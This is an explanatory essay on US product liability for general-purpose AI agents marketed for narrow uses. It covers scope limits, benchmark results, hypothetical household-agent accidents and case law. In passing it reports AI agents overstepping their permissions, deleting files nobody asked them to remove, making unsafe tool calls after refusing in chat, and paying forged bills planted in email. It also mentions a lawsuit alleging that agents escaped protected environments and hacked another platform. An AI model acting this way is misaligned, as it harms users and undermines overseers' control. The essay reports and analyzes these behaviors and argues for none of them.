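# Product liability when general-purpose AI agents are marketed for narrow uses

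## What does it mean to sell a general AI agent for a narrow use?

Product liability law makes manufacturers, distributors and sellers responsible for injuries their products cause. It took its modern form in American courts in the 1960s, in cases about power tools, cars and bottles, which usually do roughly what their names suggest. Many AI products can do much more. A company may advertise a bookkeeping assistant or a helper for health questions, but the underlying model can also write software, draft contracts and hold a conversation about almost anything. If the product causes harm, courts and legislators have to decide how much liability should depend on the use for which the company sold it.

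The question is fairly new because older commercial AI was narrow. Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts narrow models, which developers train on data from a single domain, with foundation models, which they first train on much of the text on the internet. A narrow model might drive a car or diagnose diseases, but not both. Foundation models are also called general-purpose models, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are often used in domain-specific applications.

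An AI agent is a system in which a model takes actions through tools such as email, files, a browser or payments. This differs from the legal sense of "agent", a person who represents another. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent receives a goal, breaks it into smaller tasks, acts, observes the result and revises its plan, while a person checks in far less often than the agent acts. This matters for liability because a reader can usually catch and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent with access to a bank account can turn the same error into a payment that is hard to reverse.

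The model developer trains the general-purpose model, and the vendor sells the agent under its own name for a particular job, called the marketed use. The developer and vendor are often separate companies, but sometimes they are the same one. The customer is the person or business that buys and uses the agent.

### From general model to narrow product

Vendors narrow a general model with several kinds of scope limit, meaning any measure intended to keep the agent to its marketed use.

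The cheapest way to narrow a general agent is to give it written instructions, called a system prompt, which the model receives along with the user's messages. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) compared the system prompts of multi-purpose assistants with those of products configured for one purpose. Both kinds covered the same core topics, including the model's areas of expertise and the tools it may use, but the single-purpose prompts gave more space to a persona. A system prompt changes what the model tends to do without removing any of its abilities, so the same model under a different prompt will do work that this prompt forbids.

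Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from the chosen field, alters the model itself but often leaves its general abilities largely intact. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two models on German law, and the larger one's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 71.6 to 71.0. Tang, Wang and colleagues note in *HyperRepair* (2026) that fine-tuning can weaken general capabilities, but their repair method brought fine-tuned models back to 93.4 percent of their original general score. To narrow a model's use, a vendor can also fine-tune it to refuse other work, which suits that purpose better than teaching it more law.

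Filters are separate programs that check messages on their way in or out. They leave the model unchanged and depend on recognizing what is off topic, which is hard. *Fence* (2026) presents a method for training small filters and includes a test on 200 real user queries, 46 of them off topic. The trained filter classified 76 percent correctly, slightly less than the 77 percent that a filter letting everything through would have achieved. On a score that gives both classes equal weight, the trained filter beat the alternatives, with 0.66 against 0.45 for the much larger GPT-5.2, but the sample is small and both of the trained filter's scores are too low to suggest a reliable barrier.

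Restricting an agent's tools and permissions is the firmest way to limit it, because ordinary software enforces the restriction. An agent with no payment tool cannot pay anyone. But the agent can still do anything its permitted tools allow. If it can send an email to query an invoice, it can also email a family's tax return to a stranger. Restricting tools also does not limit what the model will talk about. Conversely, a model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that five openly available models, after refusing a harmful request in conversation, made an unsafe tool call on the matching request in 10 to 52 percent of cases.

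The name and the advertisement come last. They do not change the software, but they change what a buyer expects of it, and several legal rules depend on those expectations.

### How well the limits hold

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of these methods, done at IBM on small models. Instructions alone were not enough. In one set of tests, where the permitted tasks were classification and text generation, a system prompt led the model to refuse only 42 percent of requests from unfamiliar categories. A training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of unwanted requests raised the figure to 79 percent.

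A year later, a larger test, *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), used system prompts to turn each model into 21 single-purpose agents, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt set out the agent's role, what it should and should not do, and a stock reply for anything else. The researchers then sent three kinds of message: questions within the agent's job, off-topic questions from a general-knowledge exam, and the same exam questions reworded to look like part of the job. The English results for six of the models were as follows.

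| Model | In-scope requests accepted | Plain off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the exam questions were harmless, so the results show whether the agents stayed within their assigned use but provide little evidence about injuries. Under similar instructions, one agent keeps to its assigned task and another answers nearly anything, so a vendor's choice of model does much to determine how narrow its product is. A simple fix can also help. Adding a sentence after each user message that told the model to return to its system prompt raised Llama-3.3's refusal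 rate for disguised questions from 4.2 to 85.4 percent, and the model still accepted 98.3 percent of legitimate ones. However, the same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse over 40 percent of the requests it was supposed to serve.

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations closer to real customer use than exam questions are. It gave three models five roles, including tutor, financial advisor and job interviewer, and had another model play ordinary users whose goals conflicted with the role, such as a student with an assignment due in an hour. Each pairing of model and role went through 240 conversations. Qwen3-32B in the tutor's role clearly broke its rule against giving complete solutions in 83.6 percent of conversations. Because the method searches for weak spots and returns to them, this figure does not estimate how often tutoring products fail.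 The more useful finding is that failures were concentrated where the role required the model to withhold help the user wanted, which is most of what keeping to a narrow label involves.

An agent can also overstep while staying on its assigned task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 648 tasks, each with a sufficient permitted route and a tempting shortcut through off-limits data or tools. In one, an agent assigned to draft a follow-up email searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The tasks involve no attacker. The models that completed the most tasks crossed a boundary in 43 to 61 percent of runs, although 86 percent of the tasks analyzed had been completed at least once without crossing any. Weaker models overstepped less, in part because they completed less of the work. This is also a stress test, with temptation built into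 every task. Together with the refusal results, it suggests that buying a stronger model may help with off-topic questions but may not reduce overreach on legitimate work, and could increase it.

### Two kinds of mismatch

The gap between label and product can run in either direction, and the two directions raise different complaints.

An agent can be less fit for the marketed use than the vendor claims, even if it has been specialized for that use. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medically fine-tuned model did worse on medical jargon than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a university's customized chatbot gave false answers to 25 of 50 trick questions, against 19 of 50 for ChatGPT running on the same underlying model. Fifty questions are too few to show that customization made the chatbot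 less accurate, but the results give no sign that it helped.

In the other case, the agent can do more than the vendor told the buyer. A reporter for The Information asked the website chatbot of Glean, a workplace search company, how much vodka to buy for a party, and then got medical and legal advice from it about what to do if a guest were injured. In March 2026, developers noticed that the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle would write Python code. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that one of them built a coding tool on top of the bot, and that the bot ran on IPsoft's conversation system, Amelia, not on ChatGPT.

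A general agent sold for a narrow use can attempt other tasks, but it may not do them well. A bot that will discuss an injured guest has an ability its label never mentioned, and quite possibly nobody tested that ability because it was not planned. Syed and colleagues rank uses of agents by the likely consequences of failure, with scheduling near the bottom and healthcare at the top, and warn about safeguards designed for low-risk uses being used in high-risk ones. This can easily happen when a general model has a modest label, because a user can move from a low-risk use to a high-risk one by changing the subject.

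### The household agent

To compare legal rules on the same facts, suppose a vendor sells families an agent "for household paperwork". The agent runs on a general-purpose model that the vendor licenses from a model developer. It can use the family's email, files, browser and payment account. The vendor's instructions describe the job, and the agent pays bills and deletes files without asking first. One safer default would be for the agent to ask first unless someone turned that setting off.

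In Accident A, the agent pays a forged bill. The bill arrives in an email that imitates the family's electricity company but gives a thief's bank details. The vendor advertised the agent for handling bills, so this failure falls within the marketed use. The family loses only money, a harm lawyers call pure economic loss and often treat separately. Agents are exposed to such tricks because their work includes reading strangers' emails and, as Syed and colleagues explain, current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text they read. A forged bill may not even need a hidden instruction, since it only has to look like a real bill.

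In accident B, a parent asks the agent to clean up the family's folders, and it deletes scanned records that have no other copy. Filing is household paperwork, but nobody asked the agent to delete these files. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports very similar behavior in software work. Given a casual request to clean up a folder of five files, three of four commercial and open-source coding agents deleted the only backup of some passwords along with the trash. Across 500 scenarios, agent software that stops to ask before continuing overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, depending on the model, and more permissive software in 5.4 to 27.7 percent. One product never overstepped when the request specified what it was allowed to touch, but overstepped in 17.1 percent of the paired scenarios without that passage. Families will rarely include such a passage when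 they ask an agent to tidy their folders.

Accident C is unrelated to paperwork. A parent asks the agent, which is open on the kitchen laptop, how much medicine to give a feverish child. The agent recommends too high a dose, the parent follows the advice, and the overdose injures the child. The vendor never advertised the agent for health advice, but it also did not prevent the agent from giving it.

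### The basic terms of liability law

Tort is the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. It lets someone who has been harmed claim compensation from whoever is legally responsible, even if the two have never dealt with each other. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made much of it case by case. Ramakrishnan points out that tort law applies to new technology automatically, before any legislature has acted, and that it is largely what governs the most advanced AI for now.

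Negligence is the most general tort. A defendant is liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care toward someone it had a duty to protect. Courts judge the defendant's conduct against what a careful company would have done, given what the defendant knew or should have known.

Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the seller was careless. The Supreme Court of California adopted this rule in 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, and forty-one states had it by 1976.

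American law recognizes three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes a particular unit depart from the maker's own design, such as a cracked handle on one kettle in ten thousand. A design defect is a danger shared by the whole product line, such as a handle that gets too hot to hold on every kettle. Some courts test for a design defect by weighing risks against benefits, and others ask what an ordinary user would expect. A product has a warning defect if it lacks instructions or warnings that would have let people avoid a danger they could not be expected to see.

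A warranty is a promise about the goods that forms part of the sale. An express warranty comes from the seller's own words, such as those on the box. Sales law also adds implied warranties, which the seller need not state, chiefly that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A seller that breaks a warranty is liable even if it was careful.

Misrepresentation is a false or misleading statement of fact that harms someone who relies on it. The speaker may have lied or been careless, and in some circumstances an honest mistake is enough. The product itself can be sound. A ladder that safely holds 100 kilograms has nothing wrong with it, but a seller who tells a heavier customer that it holds 150 has misrepresented it.

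## Is an AI agent a product in the eyes of the law?

Strict liability covers defective products, but not services or ideas. If the household agent is a service, a family generally has to prove that the vendor was careless, as it would against a human bookkeeper. If the harm came from ideas the agent conveyed, the family may have no claim. American courts have not settled which of these categories AI agents belong to. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

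Classifying an agent as a product matters less than the term "strict liability" suggests. As Ramakrishnan points out, the risk-utility test for design defects and the test for inadequate warnings are both close to a test of whether the company took reasonable care. The difference is often who has to prove what. Under a standard California jury instruction on design defects, a claimant who shows that a product's design was a substantial factor in causing harm wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Product liability also extends to every business in the chain of distribution, so the family could sue the vendor over a flaw in a model that the vendor only licensed.

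### Charts, mushrooms and risk scores

Courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998. A Restatement is an organized summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. It becomes law only when a court adopts it, which courts frequently do. Under section 19, a product is "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods. Services are not products, even when a business sells them.

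Software is hard to call tangible, and Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* notes that courts were traditionally hesitant to treat it as a product. Most of the argument is therefore about whether it is similar enough. (In Europe, the directive that applies from December 9, 2026 settles the point by naming software as a product.)

Aviation charts offer an early analogy. Jeppesen turned government data about airport approaches into charts that pilots used in the cockpit. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), which followed a crash near Las Vegas, a federal appeals court treated one of these charts as a defective product although every figure on it was correct. Two drawings on the chart appeared to share a scale, but their scales differed by a factor of five, which could mislead a pilot who read them at a glance. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985),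 the same court upheld strict liability for a chart on which Jeppesen had faithfully reproduced an error in the government's own landing procedure. By the same reasoning, a vendor that builds on someone else's model might be liable for defects that originate in that model.

The same court set a limit in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court ruled for the publisher, holding that a book's paper and binding are a product but that strict liability does not cover the ideas in it. It distinguished the Jeppesen charts as technical tools, comparing a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book on how to use one. It added that software that fails to produce the result for which it was designed might also be a product. This aside is not binding, but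 it is one of the more useful sentences in the case law for anyone suing over an agent.

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind a scoring system that New Jersey courts used to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial, after a released man allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the system was not a product under New Jersey law. The foundation had not distributed it commercially, and it supplied information and recommendations, which the court did not consider similar to tangible goods. The decision is nonprecedential, so later courts need not follow it. An important difference from a commercial agent is that a judge received the score and then decided what to do.

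### Apps and their features

Lawyers suing technology companies now direct their claims at particular features, following the model of *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). That case concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. Parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The appeals court let the case continue because the parents were suing Snap over its own design, not over anything a user had posted. Because their claim was for negligent design, the court did not need to decide whether Snapchat is a product for strict liability. Later plaintiffs often cite the case as if it had decided that question.

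The large social media cases followed the same approach. Hundreds of claims by minors, parents, school districts and state attorneys general reached a single federal court in Northern California. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) explain in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that the core product claims avoided third-party content and challenged design choices that allegedly fostered compulsive use. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately and held that certain features were products or product components. A month earlier, in parallel cases, a California state judge had held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims to proceed.

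The rulings conflict partly because the judges were classifying different things. A whole social network looks like a service or a forum for expression, while a parental control looks more like the child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle. Still, the two rulings give different answers to claimants with similar injuries, and neither binds the other court. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* urges California to resolve the conflict by treating platform features as products.

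The state cases have also shown that a claimant can win a negligence verdict without a ruling that software is a product. In March 2026, as SCOCAblog reports, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The verdict does not settle whether software is a product, but it makes that question less decisive when a claimant has good evidence of what the company knew.

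A Missouri appeals court held in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025) that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. This precedent is helpful for agent cases because the app mainly arranges something in the physical world. However, Lyft's app does much the same thing for every user, while a general model's output depends heavily on what the user asks.

### What *Garcia* decided

The first major ruling on a chatbot built on a general-purpose model came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court in Florida. According to her complaint, the program presented itself as a real person and as a lover. In a filing quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company replied that product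 liability does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas".

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas and words as products, but reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of alleged design defects in the app. She concluded that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

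Lawyers have described this ruling in different ways. Ramakrishnan reads it as holding that such chatbots are products. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* gives a narrower reading, in which the app is a product only where the defect lies in its design. The narrower reading is closer to the judge's words. She classified the app as a product for claims about its design, but she did not hold that the sentences a model produces are a product.

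The ruling also has limited authority. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed this one. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases.

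A missing age check is easy to classify as part of the app rather than its expressions. A character's tendency to profess love is much harder to classify, because the company shaped it through training but it appears only in words. If a harmful answer counts as a design defect whenever a different design would have prevented it, very little still counts as "ideas" rather than as part of the product. If nothing expressed in words can count as a defect, a claimant can challenge the login screen but not the model. The court did not have to choose between these readings because Garcia had alleged both kinds of defect.

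### The cases against OpenAI

The next ruling on whether AI is a product may come from San Francisco. In February 2026, National Law Review reports, a California state court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, in some cases by reinforcing delusions or endorsing suicidal thoughts. By December 1 there were 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most allege both strict product liability and negligence, and a central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's filings call it a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The families reply that choices such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety are product defects.

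A federal court in California is hearing a similar case about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief in a conspiracy against him. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the suit continue alongside the state proceedings. The claims include strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn, according to Courthouse News. Seeborg's ruling was about parallel litigation and did not address whether ChatGPT is a product, but it means that California's state and federal courts could disagree on that question, as they did about social media.

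State governments have mostly sued on other grounds. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits that eight attorneys general filed in October, after Florida sued in June. The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, a charge that a state can bring whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

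A defendant can also raise two defenses that may end a case before a court examines the design. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why a discussion forum is usually not liable for a user's libel. The protection does not cover a company that helped create the content.

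Section 230 fits AI output poorly because a chatbot composes its answers, so the company that runs it looks more like an author than a forum. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), though his remark was not a ruling. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*. The defense is stronger when a system merely repeats a third party's text, as some search summaries do.

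Courts have also become less receptive to the Section 230 defense in suits over product features. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California state judge again rejected the defense in the social media litigation and sent three cases to trial. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which presents the defendants' side, says such rulings narrow the immunity but do not abolish it.

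In Accident A, the family complains that the household agent paid a forged bill without asking, and that behavior comes from the vendor's own design. The reasoning in *Lemmon* suggests that Section 230 would not help the vendor much, even if the vendor pointed out that a thief wrote the bill.

The other defense is the First Amendment, which limits the power of courts to award damages for protected speech. Character Technologies relied on dismissed suits that had blamed music, films, television and video games for violence or suicide. Judge Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's lawyers, highlights Conway's use of Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*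 (2024). Barrett had questioned whether a decision that a company leaves to an AI system expresses any human's view.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by FIRE, a free-speech organization that disagrees with the ruling, calls the analysis cursory. The criticism has some force, since a right to receive speech belongs to the listener and need not depend on what kind of speaker produced it. Judge Conway declined to decide on the pleadings whether AI output is protected speech, and the case settled before she had to. If a higher court extends protection to chatbot conversations, claims about what a chatbot told someone will become much harder to win, but claims about age checks or spending limits should be less affected.

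### Is an agent that acts easier to classify?

*Garcia* and the coordinated OpenAI cases are mainly about conversation. The analysis is different for an agent that pays bills and deletes files, and the difference does not always help the claimant.

The objection that the harm came from ideas is weaker when an agent acts without a human decision. In *Winter*, the readers decided to eat the mushrooms, and in *Rodgers* a judge received the score and decided on the release. In Accident A, the household agent sends money to a thief without a person approving the payment. The agent is therefore closer to a compass than to a book about compasses, and even closer to the malfunctioning software that the *Winter* court mentioned. A bank transfer is also difficult to describe as speech, as is the deletion of records in Accident B.

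The objection that the agent is a service becomes stronger because the agent does the work of a bookkeeper or secretary, paying bills and keeping files in order. The vendor also probably charges a monthly fee, runs the software on remote servers and changes it often. OpenAI's argument about ChatGPT would apply at least as well to this agent.

California extended strict liability to companies that lease goods in *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), so charging a subscription should not by itself exempt a vendor from it. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), a California appeals court listed the policies behind strict liability, which Ramakrishnan quotes. They favor liability when the defendant can help make the product safe, may be the only business in the chain that the injured person can reach, and can spread the cost. The household agent's vendor seems to meet all three conditions, because it chooses the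 default settings, its name is on the agent, and it has many customers. The agent also differs from a bookkeeper, who exercises judgment for one client at a time, because the setting that lets it pay without asking goes to every household. For these reasons, the agent in Accidents A and B seems easier to call a product than a chatbot does, though a court that gives great weight to section 19's exclusion of services could disagree.

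Accident C is the difficult case because the agent only gave advice, and a wrong dose resembles a wrong entry in the mushroom encyclopedia. The parents would do better to challenge the design, for example by arguing that the vendor should not have let an agent for household paperwork answer medical questions. Under *Garcia*, that is a plausible claim about the app, but a judge could treat it as a reworded complaint about the advice.

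A plaintiff who persuades a court that an AI agent is a product may still be unable to recover the loss. The Restatement's basic rule covers harm to persons or property, and in Accident A the family lost only money. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a gambling case that Mondaq discusses, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims about the platform's design because New York law requires physical injury. Accident B is less clear, since courts may disagree about whether scanned records are property. Only Accident C involves a bodily injury, but it is also the case where the agent's status as a product is most doubtful.

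### When nothing has been sold

Product liability applies only to someone who sells a product or distributes it commercially. Ramakrishnan describes several kinds of risky conduct that it would therefore miss, or might miss, even if every AI model were a product:

- A developer stores a model carelessly, and an insider steals it and uses it to kill people.
- A developer sends a model to a government for classified testing without proper precautions, and a foreign adversary intercepts it.
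- A developer gives an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking the tester's security, and someone there misuses it.
- A developer publishes a model for anyone to download. If it did so to promote its other business, this is arguably a commercial distribution. If it had no such motive, it almost certainly is not.
- A developer keeps a model for internal use. In Ramakrishnan's example, the model works as the company's own sales agent on message boards, where it encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother.

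The last of these can arise with ordinary products. Suppose the vendor uses the household agent in its own billing office, and the agent emails one customer's tax return to another. The software is the same as the version on sale, but the vendor is using it rather than supplying it.

Courts could close these gaps by broadening the idea of distribution, as they did for leases. Ramakrishnan warns that if a free, noncommercial release counted, a hobbyist who built a free app on the released model would also join the chain of distribution and could be strictly liable for the model's defects. Negligence covers all of the situations on the list in principle, because it does not require a sale. But the injured person has to show what the company did wrong, often with little information about how it built and tested the model. Ramakrishnan would ease this burden by letting a jury infer carelessness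 when a model has plainly malfunctioned.

Recent suits over companies' internal use of AI agents do not depend on a sale either. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's complaint against OpenAI includes a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. They allege that in July hundreds of agents escaped from supposedly protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's unfair competition statute and seeks a court order, not damages.

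## Does marketing for one use change what counts as a defective design?

Even if a court accepts that the household agent is a product, the family still has to show that its design is defective. The vendor will probably argue that the agent is useful for hundreds of tasks and seldom harms anyone. The family will reply that it bought the agent to handle bills and that the agent is dangerous when used for that purpose. Both could be right, so the outcome depends on the state's test for a design defect and how much the vendor's advertising matters under that test.

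### The two tests

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, usually in comparison with a feasible safer design. Under the consumer-expectations test, it is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. California lets a claimant use either test. That rule comes from a case about a high-lift loader used on a building site. The regular operator had called in sick because he was afraid of a lift on sloping ground, so Ray Barker, who had little training, took his place. When the load seemed to tip, Barker jumped clear and was injured by a falling piece of lumber.

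Justice Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, wrote that a jury may weigh the seriousness and likelihood of the danger and the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. He placed the burden of proof on the manufacturer because it holds most of the technical evidence, and California's jury instruction still places it there. Under his test, a product that falls short of ordinary expectations is defective, and one that meets them can still be defective if a jury finds "excessive preventable danger" in its design.

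In a footnote to the opinion, Tobriner held that the trial judge was wrong to tell the jury to consider whether the loader was dangerous for its "intended use". The right standard, he wrote, is reasonably foreseeable use. The manufacturer may not have intended novices to operate the loader, but it could have foreseen that some would. Under this rule, the vendor of the household agent cannot limit its responsibility to paperwork by advertising the agent only for that use. In Accident C, the parents could still argue that a vendor should expect people to ask a talking assistant about a sick child.

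Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), by contrast, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and "the omission of the alternative design renders the product not reasonably safe" (quoted in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*). The claimant normally has to identify the alternative. Henderson and Twerski, the law professors who drafted the rule, describe this requirement in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the majority position in American courts, with some exceptions. They are defending their own work, but Ausili (1999), in *Ramifications of Denny v. Ford Motor Co*, agrees that most courts and scholars reject consumer expectations as a separate test of design. Marketing still counts under section 2(b) because, as Ausili notes, the drafters' comments treat expectations "arising from product portrayal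 and marketing" as one factor in judging the alternative design, and sometimes as the decisive one.

States differ on which tests for defective design they accept. In *Castro v. QVC Network, Inc*, Judge Calabresi (1998) listed Colorado, Florida and New Hampshire among the states that used only the risk-utility test, and Idaho, Rhode Island and Wisconsin among those that used only the consumer-expectations test. Alaska, Arizona, Hawaii, Illinois and Ohio had joined California in accepting both, while Connecticut and Washington blended them. Some states have changed their rules since 1998, so the list may not reflect current law. New York, unusually, applies the risk-utility test to strict liability claims and the consumer-expectations test to claims under the implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose.

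### A power tool, an off-road vehicle and a roasting pan

The case that established strict product liability in California involved the Shopsmith, a combination power tool that worked as a saw, a drill and a wood lathe. William Greenman watched a retailer demonstrate it and studied the manufacturer's brochure, and his wife gave him one for Christmas in 1955. Two years later he bought the attachments he needed to use it as a lathe. While he was turning a piece of wood, it flew out of the machine and struck him on the forehead. His experts testified that the screws could not hold the parts in place against normal vibration and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident.

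The manufacturer had promised in its brochure that the machine had a rugged frame and locks that would hold "through rough or precision work". A jury awarded Greenman $65,000. The manufacturer appealed, arguing that Greenman had waited too long to give the notice sales law required for a warranty claim. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, Justice Traynor (1963) held that the delay did not matter because the manufacturer's liability did not depend on a warranty. By putting the machine on the market, the manufacturer had implicitly represented that it would "safely do the jobs for which it was built". Greenman could recover whether he had relied on the brochure or had only assumed that the tool was safe.

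This helps customers of AI vendors, who would not have to prove that they had read an advertisement. It also suggests that a product with several jobs should be safe at each of them, since nothing in Traynor's reasoning implies that a safe saw makes up for a dangerous lathe. But the Shopsmith had three well-known jobs, while a developer builds a general-purpose model to do almost anything, so "the jobs for which it was built" is little guide to what a particular product must do safely. In two later cases under New York law, the courts gave more weight to what the seller promoted.

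The first began in June 1986, when Nancy Denny braked hard to avoid a deer and her Ford Bronco II rolled over. The Bronco II was a small off-road vehicle with a high center of gravity, a narrow track and a short wheelbase. Ford argued that it needed these features for rough ground, and one of its engineers testified that he would not recommend the vehicle to someone who mainly wanted a passenger car. Yet in its marketing manual, Ford advised that sales presentations should take account of the vehicle's suitability for commuting and for suburban and city driving. It also predicted that four-wheel drive would appeal to women worried about driving their children in snow. Denny and her husband had no interest in driving off-road.

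The jury found that the Bronco II was not defective under strict liability, but also that Ford had breached the implied warranty. It set damages at $3 million and, as Ausili reports, put 60 percent of the fault on Denny, which left her with $1.2 million. Ford argued that the two findings contradicted each other, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court, asked New York's highest court whether both could stand. In *Denny v. Ford Motor Co* (1995), Judge Titone, writing for six of the seven judges, answered that in principle they could. The Second Circuit then upheld the award in *Denny v. Ford Motor Company* (1996), noting that Ford could have requested clearer jury instructions.

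The product in *Castro* came to market much as many AI agents do. In 1993 the shopping channel QVC planned a Thanksgiving promotion with T-Fal, a cookware manufacturer that had no pan large enough for a turkey. T-Fal's French parent company supplied an all-purpose cooking dish that it had designed without handles, with two small ones added. QVC advertised it as suitable for a 25-pound turkey, and its presenter also recommended it for casseroles, cutlets and cookies. Loyda Castro bought one and roasted a 20-pound turkey in it. The handles had room for only two fingers of each hand. As she took the pan out of the oven, the turkey tipped toward her, she lost control, and hot fat burned her foot and ankle.

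The trial judge let the jury consider only strict liability, remarking that "you can't collect twice for the same thing", and the jury found for QVC and T-Fal. The appeals court ordered a new trial on Castro's warranty claim, in which a jury would consider whether the pan was fit for roasting a large turkey. The companies had argued that the pan had one purpose, to be "a vessel for cooking". Calabresi replied that Ford could likewise have said the Bronco II's single purpose was driving. The same reasoning should apply to an AI vendor that describes its product's only purpose as "assistance".

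### How a design can pass one test and fail the other

Calabresi called this reasoning the "dual purpose" requirement. It starts from what each claim lets a jury consider. In a strict liability case, New York juries weigh a design's risks against its usefulness to the user and to the public. They also consider how likely injury is, whether a safer design was available and would have been functional and affordable, how aware the user could have been of the danger, and whether the manufacturer could spread the cost of a change. A wide range of uses helps the defendant because every use adds to the product's benefits. A jury could decide that the Bronco II's value on rough ground outweighed the danger of rollovers on the road.

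Implied warranty comes from contract law, which protects what the buyer bargained for. Titone explained that the buyer can recover if the product was "not minimally safe for its expected purpose", even if the manufacturer acted reasonably and no better design was feasible. The product's benefits in other uses are irrelevant. A jury can therefore reject the strict liability claim and accept the warranty claim if the seller promoted the product for the use in which it proved dangerous. Titone added, however, that the warranty guarantees only a minimum level of quality and does not cover every hope a buyer may have had.

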